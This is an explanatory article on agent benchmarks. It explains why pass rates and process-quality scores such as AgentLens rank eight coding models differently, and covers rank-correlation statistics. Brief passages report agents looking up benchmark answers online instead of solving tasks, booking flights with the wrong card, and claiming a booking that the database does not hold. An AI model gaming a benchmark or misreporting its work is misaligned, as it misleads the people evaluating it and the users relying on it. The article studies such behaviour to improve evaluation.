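# Why pass rates and quality scores rank language models differently on agentic tasks

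## Two ways to score the same agent runs

A large language model can work as an agent when it has tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a file editor, and can carry out a job over many steps, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last one. Developers and researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Most agent benchmarks score each attempt as a pass or a fail and rank models by how often they pass. Others grade the work on a scale and rank models by their average grade.

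Pass rates and quality scores can rank the same models differently. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) ranked eight models both ways on the same coding tasks. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, came eighth by pass rate and third by a score for how well its successful attempts proceeded.

### One task and its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding tasks taken from open-source software projects. OpenAI and the researchers behind SWE-bench, an older and larger set, released it in August 2024. Each task begins with an issue, which is a bug report or feature request on the code-sharing site GitHub. The project's maintainers later resolved each issue.

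One issue concerns SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra. A user gave the text `(2*x)/(x-1)` to `kernS`, a function that should turn it into a formula. Python stopped with an error instead, because the function used a variable before giving it a value. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents this as an example of a well-posed task because the issue shows exactly what goes wrong and anyone can reproduce it.

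The agent receives the text of the issue and a copy of the code as it stood before the repair. It has to find the right file itself, which is hard because codebases are large and repairs are small. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the average codebase in the original benchmark had about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, while the maintainers' repair touched about 33 lines. So the agent searches, reads, runs the failing example, edits a file and runs the example again. This exchange with an environment makes the task agentic. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with ordinary prompting, where a model only answers in text. An agent's attempt at one task often uses hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write.

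When the agent stops, the evaluation software applies the agent's changes to the original code and runs two groups of tests that the agent never saw. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the faulty code and pass on the repaired code. For the SymPy task, the new test checks that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equals `2*x/(x-1)`. The PASS_TO_PASS tests passed before the repair and must still pass afterwards, which catches a change that fixes one fault but causes another. The agent gets credit only if every test in both groups passes, so a repair that fails one test scores the same as no change at all. An average task in the original SWE-bench came with about 121 tests, nine of them FAIL_TO_PASS.

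The benchmark is no longer a good measure of the best current models. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. The company's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to faulty tests and to evidence that models had seen tasks and solutions during training. The benchmark's scoring method, which uses hidden tests and gives a single verdict, is still the usual one for coding agents.

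### Runs, harnesses and the pass rate

A run is one try by an agent at a task, from the instruction to the final result. Papers also call it an attempt, a trial or a rollout. The run's trajectory is the recorded sequence of the agent's actions and the environment's responses. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. For example, a trajectory may end with the agent's message that it has booked a flight, while the airline's database holds no reservation.

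A language model cannot open a file or run a test by itself. It needs a harness (many papers say "scaffold"), which is the program that supplies tools, executes the model's commands and returns the results to the model. *Work Agents*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), defines an agent as the model and the harness together. OpenAI pointed out in 2024 that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, with one early harness and 28.3% with another. A ranking of models therefore means little unless all of them ran in the same harness, as the eight models in the AgentLens study did.

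The verifier is whatever decides if a run passes or fails. In SWE-bench Verified, it is the two groups of tests. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, also runs its verifier after the agent has finished, and checks the environment the agent leaves behind.

The pass rate is the share of runs that the verifier accepts, averaged over tasks:

$$\text{pass rate} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{i=1}^{n_t} x_{t,i}\right)$$

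In this formula *T* is the number of tasks, *n<sub>t</sub>* is the number of runs at task *t*, and *x<sub>t,i</sub>* is 1 if the verifier accepts run *i* and 0 otherwise. The formula averages the runs within each task before averaging across tasks, so every task counts equally, however many runs it has. Suppose an agent passes one of two runs at one task and all ten runs at another. Its pass rate is the mean of 50% and 100%, or 75%. Pooling all twelve runs would give 92%, because the easier task has more runs.

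Several runs per task are useful because the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026), for instance, averages four independent runs on each of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks and scores unfinished tasks as zero. It reports the result as "pass@1", a common label for the chance of success on a single try.

### Four things called a quality score

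"Quality score" has no comparable standard definition. Researchers use the phrase, or something close to it, for at least four kinds of number.

**Partial credit.** A rubric is a list of written criteria, often weighted, for grading a run or its product. Partial credit is the total weight of the criteria that the run meets. *MyPCBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf, has 3 to 13 criteria per task, with weights that sum to one. If a task had three criteria weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a run that met the first two would score 0.8. An LLM judge, which is a language model that grades another model's work, reviews the whole trajectory, including screenshots, once for each criterion.

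The same marks can also produce a pass or a fail. *MyPCBench* reports a "perfect rate" beside its partial-credit score, and there the run with 0.8 counts as zero. *ShellBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday tasks, also passes a rubric-graded task only if the run meets every criterion. A rubric can thus serve as a verifier or as a quality score, depending on how one adds up the marks. Rubrics also vary in length. The professional tasks in *APEX-Agents* (2026) have about four criteria each on average, and the research tasks in *LifeSearch* (2026) about twenty. With equal weights, a run that misses one criterion would lose a quarter of the partial credit if there are four and a twentieth if there are twenty. Under an all-or-nothing rule, it would fail in both cases.

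**Product quality.** A reviewer can instead judge the quality of the delivered work, such as a code change, a report or a spreadsheet. *K-Bench* (2026) does this for scientific requests from real users. Its judge gives whole-number grades from 0 to 10 on several dimensions, with written descriptions for grades 0, 3, 5, 8 and 10. An 8 means that a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits. A 5 means that the work fits the description for that grade, not that the agent met half of the requirements.

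**Process quality.** The third kind grades how the agent worked, based on its trajectory. Sahoo and colleagues compare each run with other successful runs at the same task and check whether exploring, editing and testing came in a sensible order. For one task, a repair to the Python library Requests, they show five passing runs by five models, with scores from 22 to 88 out of 100. GPT-4o scored 88 with a run of 11 steps, in which it located the faulty call, fixed it, added a test, ran the relevant tests and reviewed the change. GPT-4.1 scored 22 and spent most of its 34 steps rereading and searching files.

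Trajectories can also reveal behavior that the final result doesn't show. Kapoor and colleagues found in their logs that some agents had looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task, and others had booked flights with the wrong credit card.

Some tasks have a natural measure of quality, such as runtime. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) asks agents to make existing programs faster and scores a correct result by the fraction of the original runtime it saves. Cutting a program from 60 seconds to 30 scores 0.5, and cutting it to 15 scores 0.75. Failed runs and correct programs that are no faster than before score zero.

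A verifier can take the same sort of measurement but record only pass or fail. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to speed up a slow database query. The test times the new query, compares the time with a threshold and then discards the time, as Dong, Zhan and Hu point out in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026). They found that 18 of the benchmark's 89 tasks have tests that compare a quantity with a threshold in this way.

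The graders behind these scores have different weaknesses. Grading code is cheap to run and gives reproducible results, but it can reject valid work that its author did not foresee. An LLM judge can grade open-ended work, but it may score the same output differently the second time. Anthropic's guide treats human review as the reference standard and recommends calibrating LLM judges against human experts, but human review is slow and expensive.

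### Opposite orders from the same runs

An invented example shows how much the two rankings can differ. Models A, B and C each attempt the same five coding tasks, with one run per task. Hidden tests determine whether each run passes. A reviewer who does not know the test results grades the product quality of each code change from 0 to 10.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Pass rate | Mean quality |
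|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass, 5 | pass, 5 | pass, 4 | pass, 5 | fail, 1 | 80% | 4.0 |
| B | pass, 7 | pass, 6 | fail, 4 | pass, 6 | fail, 2 | 60% | 5.0 |
| C | pass, 9 | fail, 6 | fail, 5 | pass, 8 | fail, 2 | 40% | 6.0 |

Model A passes four of the five tasks, B three and C two, for pass rates of 80%, 60% and 40%. The mean quality grade is (5 + 5 + 4 + 5 + 1) / 5 = 4.0 for A, (7 + 6 + 4 + 6 + 2) / 5 = 5.0 for B, and (9 + 6 + 5 + 8 + 2) / 5 = 6.0 for C. The models rank A, B, C by pass rate and C, B, A by mean quality, so Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between rankings, is −1 (a complete reversal).

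Task 2 shows how this can happen without a scoring mistake. A's change works, but it repeats the same block of code in three places, which the tests don't detect and the reviewer dislikes. C's change is short and clear, but it mishandles an empty input that one hidden test checks. C's change deserves to fail the tests, though a reviewer who cares mostly about how easy the code is to maintain can still reasonably prefer it.

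Two real rankings can disagree for several reasons. The quality average may cover only some of the runs. Over passing runs alone, the three models would score 4.75, 6.33 and 8.5, and C's score would come from just two runs. The threshold for passing may favor one model. If only work graded 7 or better passed, A would have no passes, B one and C two, the same order as the quality ranking. The pass rule may also ignore something that the grade counts, such as duplicated code or wasted steps. Either score may contain errors, because a bad test can reject a correct fix and a judge can overrate a neat one that does not work. Some of the difference may also be chance. With a single run per task, B would have overtaken A on pass rate if A had failed Task 4 and B had passed Task 3.

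## Eight coding models ranked by result and by process

In a study by Sahoo and colleagues, GPT-4o ranked eighth of eight models by pass rate but third by process quality. The study, first posted in May 2026 and revised in November, started with 2,614 runs on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. All eight models worked in the same harness, OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents. The tasks' tests determined whether each run passed. A separate program, AgentLens, then graded the trajectory by fixed rules, without an LLM judge.

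AgentLens compares each run with successful runs at the same task, and only 47 of the 60 tasks had enough successful runs. Both rankings therefore exclude tasks that hardly any model could solve. They use 1,815 runs at the remaining 47 tasks, and 1,136 of those runs passed. Each model has between 187 and 245 runs, or roughly four or five per task.

Three of the models are Anthropic's (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6) and four are OpenAI's (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex). The eighth is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They came out between 2024 and early 2026, and all three companies have since released stronger models.

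### From a trajectory to a score

AgentLens first gives every action one of four labels. Exploration means searching and reading code, implementation means editing source files, and verification means running tests or checking for errors. Orchestration covers thinking steps and bookkeeping.

The tool often determines the label. Using a search tool counts as exploration, and editing a source file counts as implementation. Terminal commands are harder to label because an agent can use them to look around or to check its work. If AgentLens gave all terminal commands the same label, 70% to 80% of the steps in its references would fall into one category. It therefore applies seven rules, in a fixed order, that also depend on what has already happened in the run. For example, AgentLens checks whether the agent has edited any source file yet, and whether the file it is opening is a test or one that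 it changed earlier.

Second, AgentLens builds a reference for each task by merging five passing runs into a prefix tree acceptor, a branching graph in which runs share a path until their steps are no longer equivalent. Two steps are equivalent if, for instance, they concern the same function, overlap in at least 30% of the lines they read or edit, or use similar search commands. In one task from Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, the graph forks at the eighth step into two workable kinds of repair. If a new run edits a third file at that point, AgentLens can report that the run left both known routes there.

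AgentLens then computes four signals for the run it is grading.

Structural alignment, $\Phi_{\text{struct}}$, compares the run with the best-fitting path through the graph. It is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of the path's steps that the run contains in order, and the share of the run's steps that have a match on the path. A run that contains all six steps of a path in order, plus two others, has shares of 1 and 0.75 and an alignment of 0.86, or 86 out of 100.

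Set coverage, $\Phi_{\text{cov}}$, is the percentage of steps across all branches of the graph that the run contains, in any order. A run that contains 12 of 15 steps scores 80.

Coherence, $\Phi_{\text{coh}}$, makes no use of the reference. It combines the order of the run's labels with a penalty for blind retries:

$$\Phi_{\text{coh}} = \frac{p + c}{p + c + b + \epsilon}\times\left(1 - \frac{r}{T}\right)$$

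*p* is the number of forward moves (such as from exploration to implementation), *c* is the number of moves into orchestration, and *b* is the number of backward moves (such as from verification to exploration). *T* is the total number of moves from one step to the next, *r* is the number of blind retries (repeats of nearly the same action), and *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A run that explores, edits and tests in that order, with no blind retries, scores 1. A run with six forward moves, two backward moves, four moves within a stage and four blind retries scores about 0.5.

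The temporal profile, $\Phi_{\text{temp}}$, concerns timing. AgentLens cuts the run into three equal parts and compares the mix of labels in each part with the mix in the reference:

$$\Phi_{\text{temp}} = 1 - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\text{JSD}\left(P^{(k)}_{\text{run}} \,\|\, P^{(k)}_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. An agent that runs tests at the start and reads code at the end scores low here if successful runs did the reverse.

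A weighted sum of the four signals gives the combined score *f*:

$$f = 0.20\,\Phi_{\text{struct}} + 0.15\,\Phi_{\text{cov}} + 0.30\,(100\,\Phi_{\text{coh}}) + 0.35\,(100\,\Phi_{\text{temp}})$$

Sahoo and colleagues illustrate each signal with a tidy and a chaotic example. A run with all four tidy values (86, 80, 1.00 and 0.92) would have an *f* of 91, and a run with all four chaotic values (27, 20, 0.51 and 0.38) would have an *f* of 37.

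The model ranking uses a different number, the report score *q*. With *B* for the part of the score that reflects the process, it has the form

$$q = B + 10\,O$$

where *O* is 1 if the run passed and 0 if it failed. The two scores have separate jobs. The combined score *f* has no outcome term, so it can test whether passing and failing runs differ in process. A test of that kind with *q* would be circular, because a pass raises *q* by ten points. AgentLens uses *q* to rank the models and to sort passing runs into three tiers, called Ideal, Solid and Lucky. A passing run with a *q* below 46.4 is a Lucky Pass. There are 122 of these among the 1,136 passing runs, or 10.7%, along with 229 Ideal and 785 Solid runs.

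### Eight models in two orders

The quality column below gives conditional quality, the mean *q* over a model's passing runs. Every passing run gets the same ten points for its outcome, so those points don't affect the quality ranking. The pass rate is the share of a model's runs that passed, without averaging within tasks first.

| Model | Rank by pass rate | Rank by quality | Pass rate | Conditional quality | Lucky share of passes |
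|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 2 | 87.9% | 66.2 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 1 | 86.8% | 67.4 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6 | 77.3% | 56.7 | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 4 | 7 | 64.6% | 56.1 | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5 | 8 | 59.9% | 54.7 | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 6 | 5 | 45.9% | 58.3 | 15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 4 | 42.9% | 59.2 | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 3 | 34.9% | 63.4 | 4.1% |

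No model has the same rank in both orders. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 swap the top two places, but they differ by only about one point in pass rate and in quality. Lower down, the changes are larger. GPT-4o rises five places and Gemini 2.5 Pro rises three, while Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-4.1 each fall three. Kendall's tau between the two orders is 0.07, which means they are almost unrelated.

The quality scores also span a much narrower range than the pass rates, less than 13 points compared with 53 percentage points. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex differ by only 0.6 points in quality, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex differ by 0.9.

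GPT-4o's score of 63.4 is an average over 73 passing runs, and Sonnet 4.5's 67.4 is an average over 197. Sahoo and colleagues say that GPT-4o's average may partly reflect which tasks it solves, because it passes less often. GPT-4o still ranks third when they count only the 22 tasks that all eight models solved at least once.

The three models that fall furthest also have the largest Lucky shares. One of them, Opus 4.6, passes more than three-quarters of its runs, but nearly a fifth of those passes are Lucky. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, has one Lucky Pass in 196.

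### Five kinds of Lucky Pass

AgentLens uses a fixed sequence of checks to sort the Lucky Passes into five kinds. The sorting depends partly on wasted steps, such as blind retries, loops and needless file searches. A pattern that also occurs in the reference does not count as waste.

| Kind | Runs | Mean steps | Mean wasted steps | Mean tokens | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 34,000 | Opus 4.6 (17) |
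| Brute-force convergence | 42 | 35.6 | 19.6 | 857,000 | GPT-4.1 (18) |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 | 12.1 | 1.2 | 162,000 | GPT-5.2-Codex (14) |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | 50.4 | 3.2 | 1,377,000 | GPT-4.1 (5) |
| Divergent but valid | 15 | 15.5 | 0.7 | 233,000 | Opus 4.6 (5) |

A minimal and unverified pass takes at most eight steps, wastes none and includes no test. Opus 4.6, which tended to find the fix quickly and stop, produced nearly all of these passes.

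In brute-force convergence, the agent retries or loops until something works. The category is broad and includes a run by GPT-5.2-Codex on Matplotlib, a plotting library, in which the agent spent its first four steps in the wrong directory. It then found the right file, wrote a script that reproduced the fault, fixed it with a single edit, and tested the result, including some edge cases. AgentLens counted 12 of the 18 steps as waste, but many developers would want an agent to work as this one did in the second half of the run.

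AgentLens labels a pass an incomplete implementation when the agent appears to have made only part of the repair and the tests missed the gap. The two Codex models account for 26 of the 41 cases. The label is based on overlap with the reference, which averages 16.7% for this category. AgentLens assigned all the categories automatically, so the label does not mean that a person found something missing in the code.

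Of the eight models, only GPT-4.1 explores excessively. On one Django task, it made a one-line fix, adding a missing argument, and the relevant tests passed at step 43. It then took 57 more exploratory steps, repeatedly reading the same directories. The whole run used 2.62 million tokens.

The last kind, divergent but valid, contains the runs that no earlier check caught. Sahoo and colleagues consider it the least worrying, and one of their examples hardly seems lucky. GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced a bug in the documentation tool Sphinx, fixed it, confirmed the fix and ran a further test. The run scored 37 because it contained only 11.3% of the steps in the reference.

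Missing verification is recorded as a fault in 94.3% of the 122 Lucky Passes, but 65 of those runs contain at least one verification step. The fault therefore can't always mean that a run did no checking at all.

### Five passing runs at one task

The task psf_requests-1724 produced 16 Lucky Passes, more than any other. This is the repair to the Requests library in which five passing runs scored between 22 and 88. The relevant line converts the name of a web request's method, such as GET, to capital letters. The five runs compare as follows:

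| Model | *q* | Steps | Coherence | Coverage | Tier or kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88 | 11 | 1.00 | 80% | Ideal |
| Opus 4.5 | 67 | 28 | 0.53 | 64% | Solid |
| Opus 4.6 | 33 | 4 | 0.50 | 12% | Lucky: minimal and unverified |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 32 | 6 | 0.40 | 12% | Lucky: incomplete implementation |
| GPT-4.1 | 22 | 34 | 0.03 | 16% | Lucky: brute-force convergence |

GPT-4o tested and reviewed its repair. Opus 4.5 also solved the task but looked through more of the code than it needed to. Opus 4.6 made a targeted edit and stopped after four steps without testing it. The 55-point gap between GPT-4o and Opus 4.6 reflects how the two agents worked. None of the four signals measures whether the final code is correct or easy to read, so the two edits could be equally good.

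The other two runs appear in the data as passes, but without an edit to the library they should have failed the task's FAIL_TO_PASS tests. GPT-5.3-Codex listed the workspace, read some files, searched for the faulty call and wrote a short script to reproduce the fault before the run ended. AgentLens labeled the script as implementation, but the agent never edited the library itself. Sahoo and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's long search as having no edit either.

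One possible explanation is that the tests passed on the original code anyway. The standard SWE-bench software rejects an empty change without running any tests, but it does not check whether a change touches the relevant source code. The result depends on the test files that the maintainers modified, as *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out. GPT-5.3-Codex's script could therefore have counted as a change. The same explanation fits GPT-4.1's run only if that run left a new or altered file behind. Some SWE-bench tests also depend on external services. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that eight Requests tasks in SWE-bench Verified contact httpbin.org, which can return temporary errors under heavy load.

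Such an error would normally make good code fail, which is the opposite of what happened here. But it could lead to a false pass if the website was failing when the benchmark's builders first ran a test on the original code. They would have recorded the test as one that passes only after a repair, and it would later pass without one. No published evidence shows that this happened with task 1724, but unstable verdicts do occur elsewhere in the SWE-bench family. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) identified 34 tasks in SWE-bench Lite whose tests could accept a solution on one run and reject it on another.

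The records could also be wrong. An agent can edit a file with a terminal command, and AgentLens might not count that as an edit. This could have happened in GPT-4.1's 34 steps, but it is less plausible for GPT-5.3-Codex, whose six steps the paper describes. A log might also be missing its last steps, or a pass might have been recorded for the wrong run. Someone could check by running the tests on the original code and then on the files each agent left.

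The answer affects more than two runs because this task supplies 13% of all Lucky Passes. If its tests accept unrepaired code, some of those passes are verifier errors rather than careless successes.

### How well the score measures good work

The best-supported part of AgentLens is its labeling of actions. Five software engineers and two language models independently labeled 200 actions. They reached a consensus on 192, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.933 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). AgentLens matched the consensus label for 93.8% of those actions.

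Sahoo and colleagues explain most of the remaining errors as file reads after an edit, which annotators labeled verification and AgentLens labeled exploration. But their figures for each label show the opposite pattern. AgentLens missed only one of the 55 verification actions, while it gave that label to nine actions that the annotators had labeled differently. It therefore tends to give agents slightly too much credit for checking their work, though it makes few errors overall.

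Accurate labels are necessary but not sufficient for a good process score. The researchers chose the weights in *f* by varying them in steps of 0.05 and keeping the combination that best separated passes from failures in a pilot set of 278 runs at ten other tasks. They measured separation by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen passing run scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one. AUROC was 0.755 on the pilot set and 0.766 on the 1,815 runs; guessing would give 0.5.

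The second figure is a fair test because the weights were final before the larger evaluation began. It shows that passing runs tend to resemble other passing runs more than failing runs do. A simpler method, which compares each run with its single closest match, did a little better, at 0.805, but the graph has the advantage of showing where a run departed from the known routes.

The Lucky cutoff also comes from the pilot set, where 46.4 was the value of *f* that best separated passes from failures. The researchers then applied the same number to *q*. A Lucky Pass is therefore, roughly, a pass whose process resembles that of a failure. This is a reasonable warning sign, but it isn't evidence that the agent succeeded by luck.

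The cutoff also means something different on the new scale, because every pass has ten points in *q* that do not exist in *f*. A passing run is therefore Lucky only if its process part is below 36.4. A different cutoff would change the Lucky shares, and perhaps the order of the models by Lucky share, but it would not change the ranking by mean quality.

Sahoo and colleagues raised and lowered each weight by 0.05 on the pilot set, and AUROC fell by at most 0.006. Removing a whole signal lowered it by 0.016 to 0.037, with the temporal profile causing the largest drop. The exact weights therefore matter little for telling passes from failures. This check does not show whether the eight models would keep their order under other weights. Some might not, because the gaps between neighbors are as small as 0.6 points.

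The paper reports no test of *q* against an independent judgment of the work. The engineers who labeled actions did not grade whole runs. The researchers also did not check whether passing runs with low scores contain more hidden faults, or whether maintainers would be less willing to accept them. They recommend using process scores alongside functional tests, security review and human judgment, and warn that a high-scoring run can still produce incorrect or insecure code.

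Some of the score's criteria are also debatable as standards of good work. A move from verification back to exploration lowers coherence, although a developer whose test has just failed would normally go back and read the code. Some kinds of waste are also more common in Ideal runs than in Lucky ones. Regression loops, in which an agent falls back to an earlier stage of the work, occur in 47.6% of Ideal runs and 18.0% of Lucky ones, and redundant steps occur in 57.2% and 24.6%. The researchers attribute this to Ideal runs being longer and more thorough. Blind retries, where they occur, waste more steps in Lucky runs (11.4) than in Ideal ones (2.7). A low score can therefore mean that an agent floundered or that it left out steps that other successful runs contained.

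An agent can lose points just for solving a task in an unusual way, because three of the four signals, with 70% of the weight in *f*, compare the run with the reference. About 53% of passing runs are what Sahoo and colleagues call efficient but atypical. These runs are orderly enough to stay out of the Lucky tier, but they typically score between 55 and 72 because their structural alignment with the reference is only 0.30 to 0.55.

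The researchers tested this objection for the Lucky shares by excluding the 15 divergent-but-valid passes. The overall share fell from 10.7% to 9.4%, and the order of the models by Lucky share did not change. The check covers only the passes that AgentLens itself recognized as valid alternatives. A complete repair by an unfamiliar route could still be labeled an incomplete implementation, because that label depends on overlap with the reference. The check also leaves the mean quality scores unadjusted.

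A reference graph built from more runs would include more of the valid routes, but it can become too large to use for scoring. In the pilot, graphs built from two runs had an average AUROC of 0.749 and could score all 41 samples of tasks and reference runs. Graphs built from five runs averaged 0.777 but could score only 31 samples. The standard deviations were above 0.2, so the difference in AUROC is weak evidence for choosing five runs.

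A model might also score well because its own runs are in the reference. The researchers rebuilt the graphs without any runs by the model being graded, and compared the scores with those from graphs that could include them. Scores fell for seven of the eight models, including drops of 3.8 points for Opus 4.5, 3.7 for GPT-4o and 1.5 for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1's score did not change. The advantage for some models is larger than most of the gaps between adjacent models in the table, but the ranking without a model's own runs was the same as the published one, with GPT-4o third.

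This check removes one model at a time, not all of a developer's models. The three Claude models produced 580 of the 1,136 passing runs, so the reference for Sonnet 4.5 could still contain many runs by the two Opus models. If related models work in similar ways, some of the advantage would remain. This objection applies less to GPT-4o, because the other three OpenAI models produced only a third of the passing runs and all scored well below it.

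Lucky Passes can enter the references too, and 30 of the 47 tasks had at least one among their passing runs. When the researchers excluded Lucky Passes from the rebuilt graphs, the Lucky share rose from 8.3% to 9.2%, and the order of the models across all 47 tasks stayed the same. (The starting figure differs from 10.7% because the rebuilt graphs merge a different selection of runs.) Moderate changes to the rules for matching steps did not alter the order either. But the choice of reference runs can make a large difference on a single task. When the researchers varied which four runs they merged for one Astropy task, the average AUROC ranged from 0.667 to 1.000.

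## Measuring how far two rankings disagree

The simplest measure of disagreement is the rank shift, the difference between a model's places in two rankings. In the AgentLens study, GPT-4o's rank shift is five places. But a rank shift describes only one model, and it ignores the distances between scores. GPT-5.2-Codex fell from fourth place to seventh, but its quality score was only 3.1 points below that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which placed fourth.

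A rank correlation coefficient summarizes in one number how closely two rankings agree across all the models. The two common ones, Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau, range from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for identical rankings.

### Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau

Spearman's rho squares each rank shift, so large shifts count much more than small ones, and upward and downward shifts do not cancel out.

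| Model | Rank by pass rate | Rank by quality | Shift (*d*) | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6 | −3 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 4 | 7 | −3 | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5 | 8 | −3 | 9 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 6 | 5 | +1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 4 | +3 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 3 | +5 | 25 |

The squares sum to 64. For *n* models without ties,

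$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 64}{8 \times 63} = 0.24$$

GPT-4o alone contributes 25 of the 64.

Kendall's tau compares the models two at a time. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same model ahead and discordant if they do not. Eight models form 28 pairs, of which 15 are concordant and 13 discordant, so

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2} = \frac{15 - 13}{28} = 0.07$$

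If neither ranking has ties, (τ + 1)/2 is the probability that both put a randomly chosen pair of models in the same order. Here it is 15/28, or about 54%, slightly above the 50% expected if the rankings were unrelated.

The two rankings agree on which two models are best but largely reverse the order of the other six, which this single number does not show. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 beat each of the other six models in both rankings, which accounts for 12 of the 15 concordant pairs. Among those other six, only three pairs are concordant and 12 are discordant, for a tau of −0.6.

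*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tested whether a subset of a benchmark's tasks could reproduce the ranking from the full set. In the least favorable of five tests, the best way of choosing tasks gave a tau of 0.80, so 90% of pairs kept their order. Some of that agreement is automatic because the chosen tasks also count toward the full ranking. Even so, dropping a large share of the tasks changed those rankings far less than switching from pass rate to process quality changed the AgentLens ranking.

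Rho is usually further from zero than tau for the same pair of rankings, so one study's rho is not comparable with another's tau.

Ties require a small correction. A pair that is tied in one ranking is neither concordant nor discordant, and the version of tau called tau-b adjusts the denominator:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(n_0-n_1)(n_0-n_2)}}$$

Here *n*<sub>0</sub> is the total number of pairs, and *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of pairs tied in each ranking. Treating Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 as tied on pass rate would remove one discordant pair and make tau-b 3/√(27 × 28), or 0.11. With ties, (τ + 1)/2 only approximates the share of pairs in the same order.

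### What eight models can establish

A common test rejects the idea that two rankings are unrelated if tau reaches a critical value. For eight items, the exact critical value is 0.643 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, according to the University of York's *Upper Critical Values for Kendall’s Rank Correlation Coefficient τ̂*. To reach it, the rankings can have at most five discordant pairs out of 28. Of the 40,320 possible orders of eight models, only 628 are that close to a given ranking. The corresponding critical value for Spearman's rho is 0.738, according to SaskOER's *Rank Correlation Coefficient Critical Values Table* (2020).

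The AgentLens values of 0.07 and 0.24 are far below these thresholds. About 45% of all possible orders of the eight models would agree with the pass-rate ranking at least as well as the quality ranking does. These results therefore provide no evidence that pass rate and process quality are correlated.

They don't show that the two are unrelated either. With seven discordant pairs, tau would be 0.5 and three-quarters of the pairs would agree, but the result would still not be significant. Removing a single model can also change tau a lot. It would rise to 0.24 without GPT-4o and fall to −0.14 without Opus 4.5.

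Other comparisons of agent rankings have the same problem. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) tested whether an alternative score matches how agents rank elsewhere more closely than the mean score does. Point estimates favored the alternative, but every interval for the difference in tau-b included zero because few models had results on both sides of the comparison.

Critical values are useful for drawing conclusions about models in general, but they assume that the models are roughly a random sample. The eight in AgentLens come from three companies, and some are closely related. Someone choosing among these eight instead needs to know whether the order would change with other tasks or new runs, which resampling can address.

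### When first place matters most

Rho and tau treat all places alike. If two rankings of eight models differ only because first and second place are swapped, tau is 0.93. It is also 0.93 if only seventh and eighth are swapped, although a buyer who wants the best model would care only about the swap at the top.

This can make rankings look more different than they are for practical purposes. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (Vigna, 2014) compares several ways of ranking Wikipedia pages by importance. The top 20 pages by number of incoming links were nearly the same as the top 20 by PageRank, a measure that also considers which pages the links come from. But tau between the two full rankings was only 0.75, because of noise among the many obscure pages.

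Vigna's remedy is a weighted tau, in which some pairs count more than others:

$$\tau_w = \frac{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\, s_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}}$$

In this version for rankings without ties, *s<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 for a concordant pair and −1 for a discordant one. A simple choice of weight is 1/*i* + 1/*j*, where *i* and *j* are the two models' ranks. The pair ranked first and second then has a weight of 1.5, and the pair ranked seventh and eighth has 0.27. Swapping the top two models gives a weighted tau of 0.84, while swapping the bottom two gives 0.97.

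For the AgentLens models, the weighted tau is 0.37 with weights from the pass-rate ranks and 0.29 with weights from the quality ranks. Both are well above the ordinary tau of 0.07 because the two rankings agree on the top two models. Both values are still low, and they depend on the choice of weights, for which there is no single right answer.

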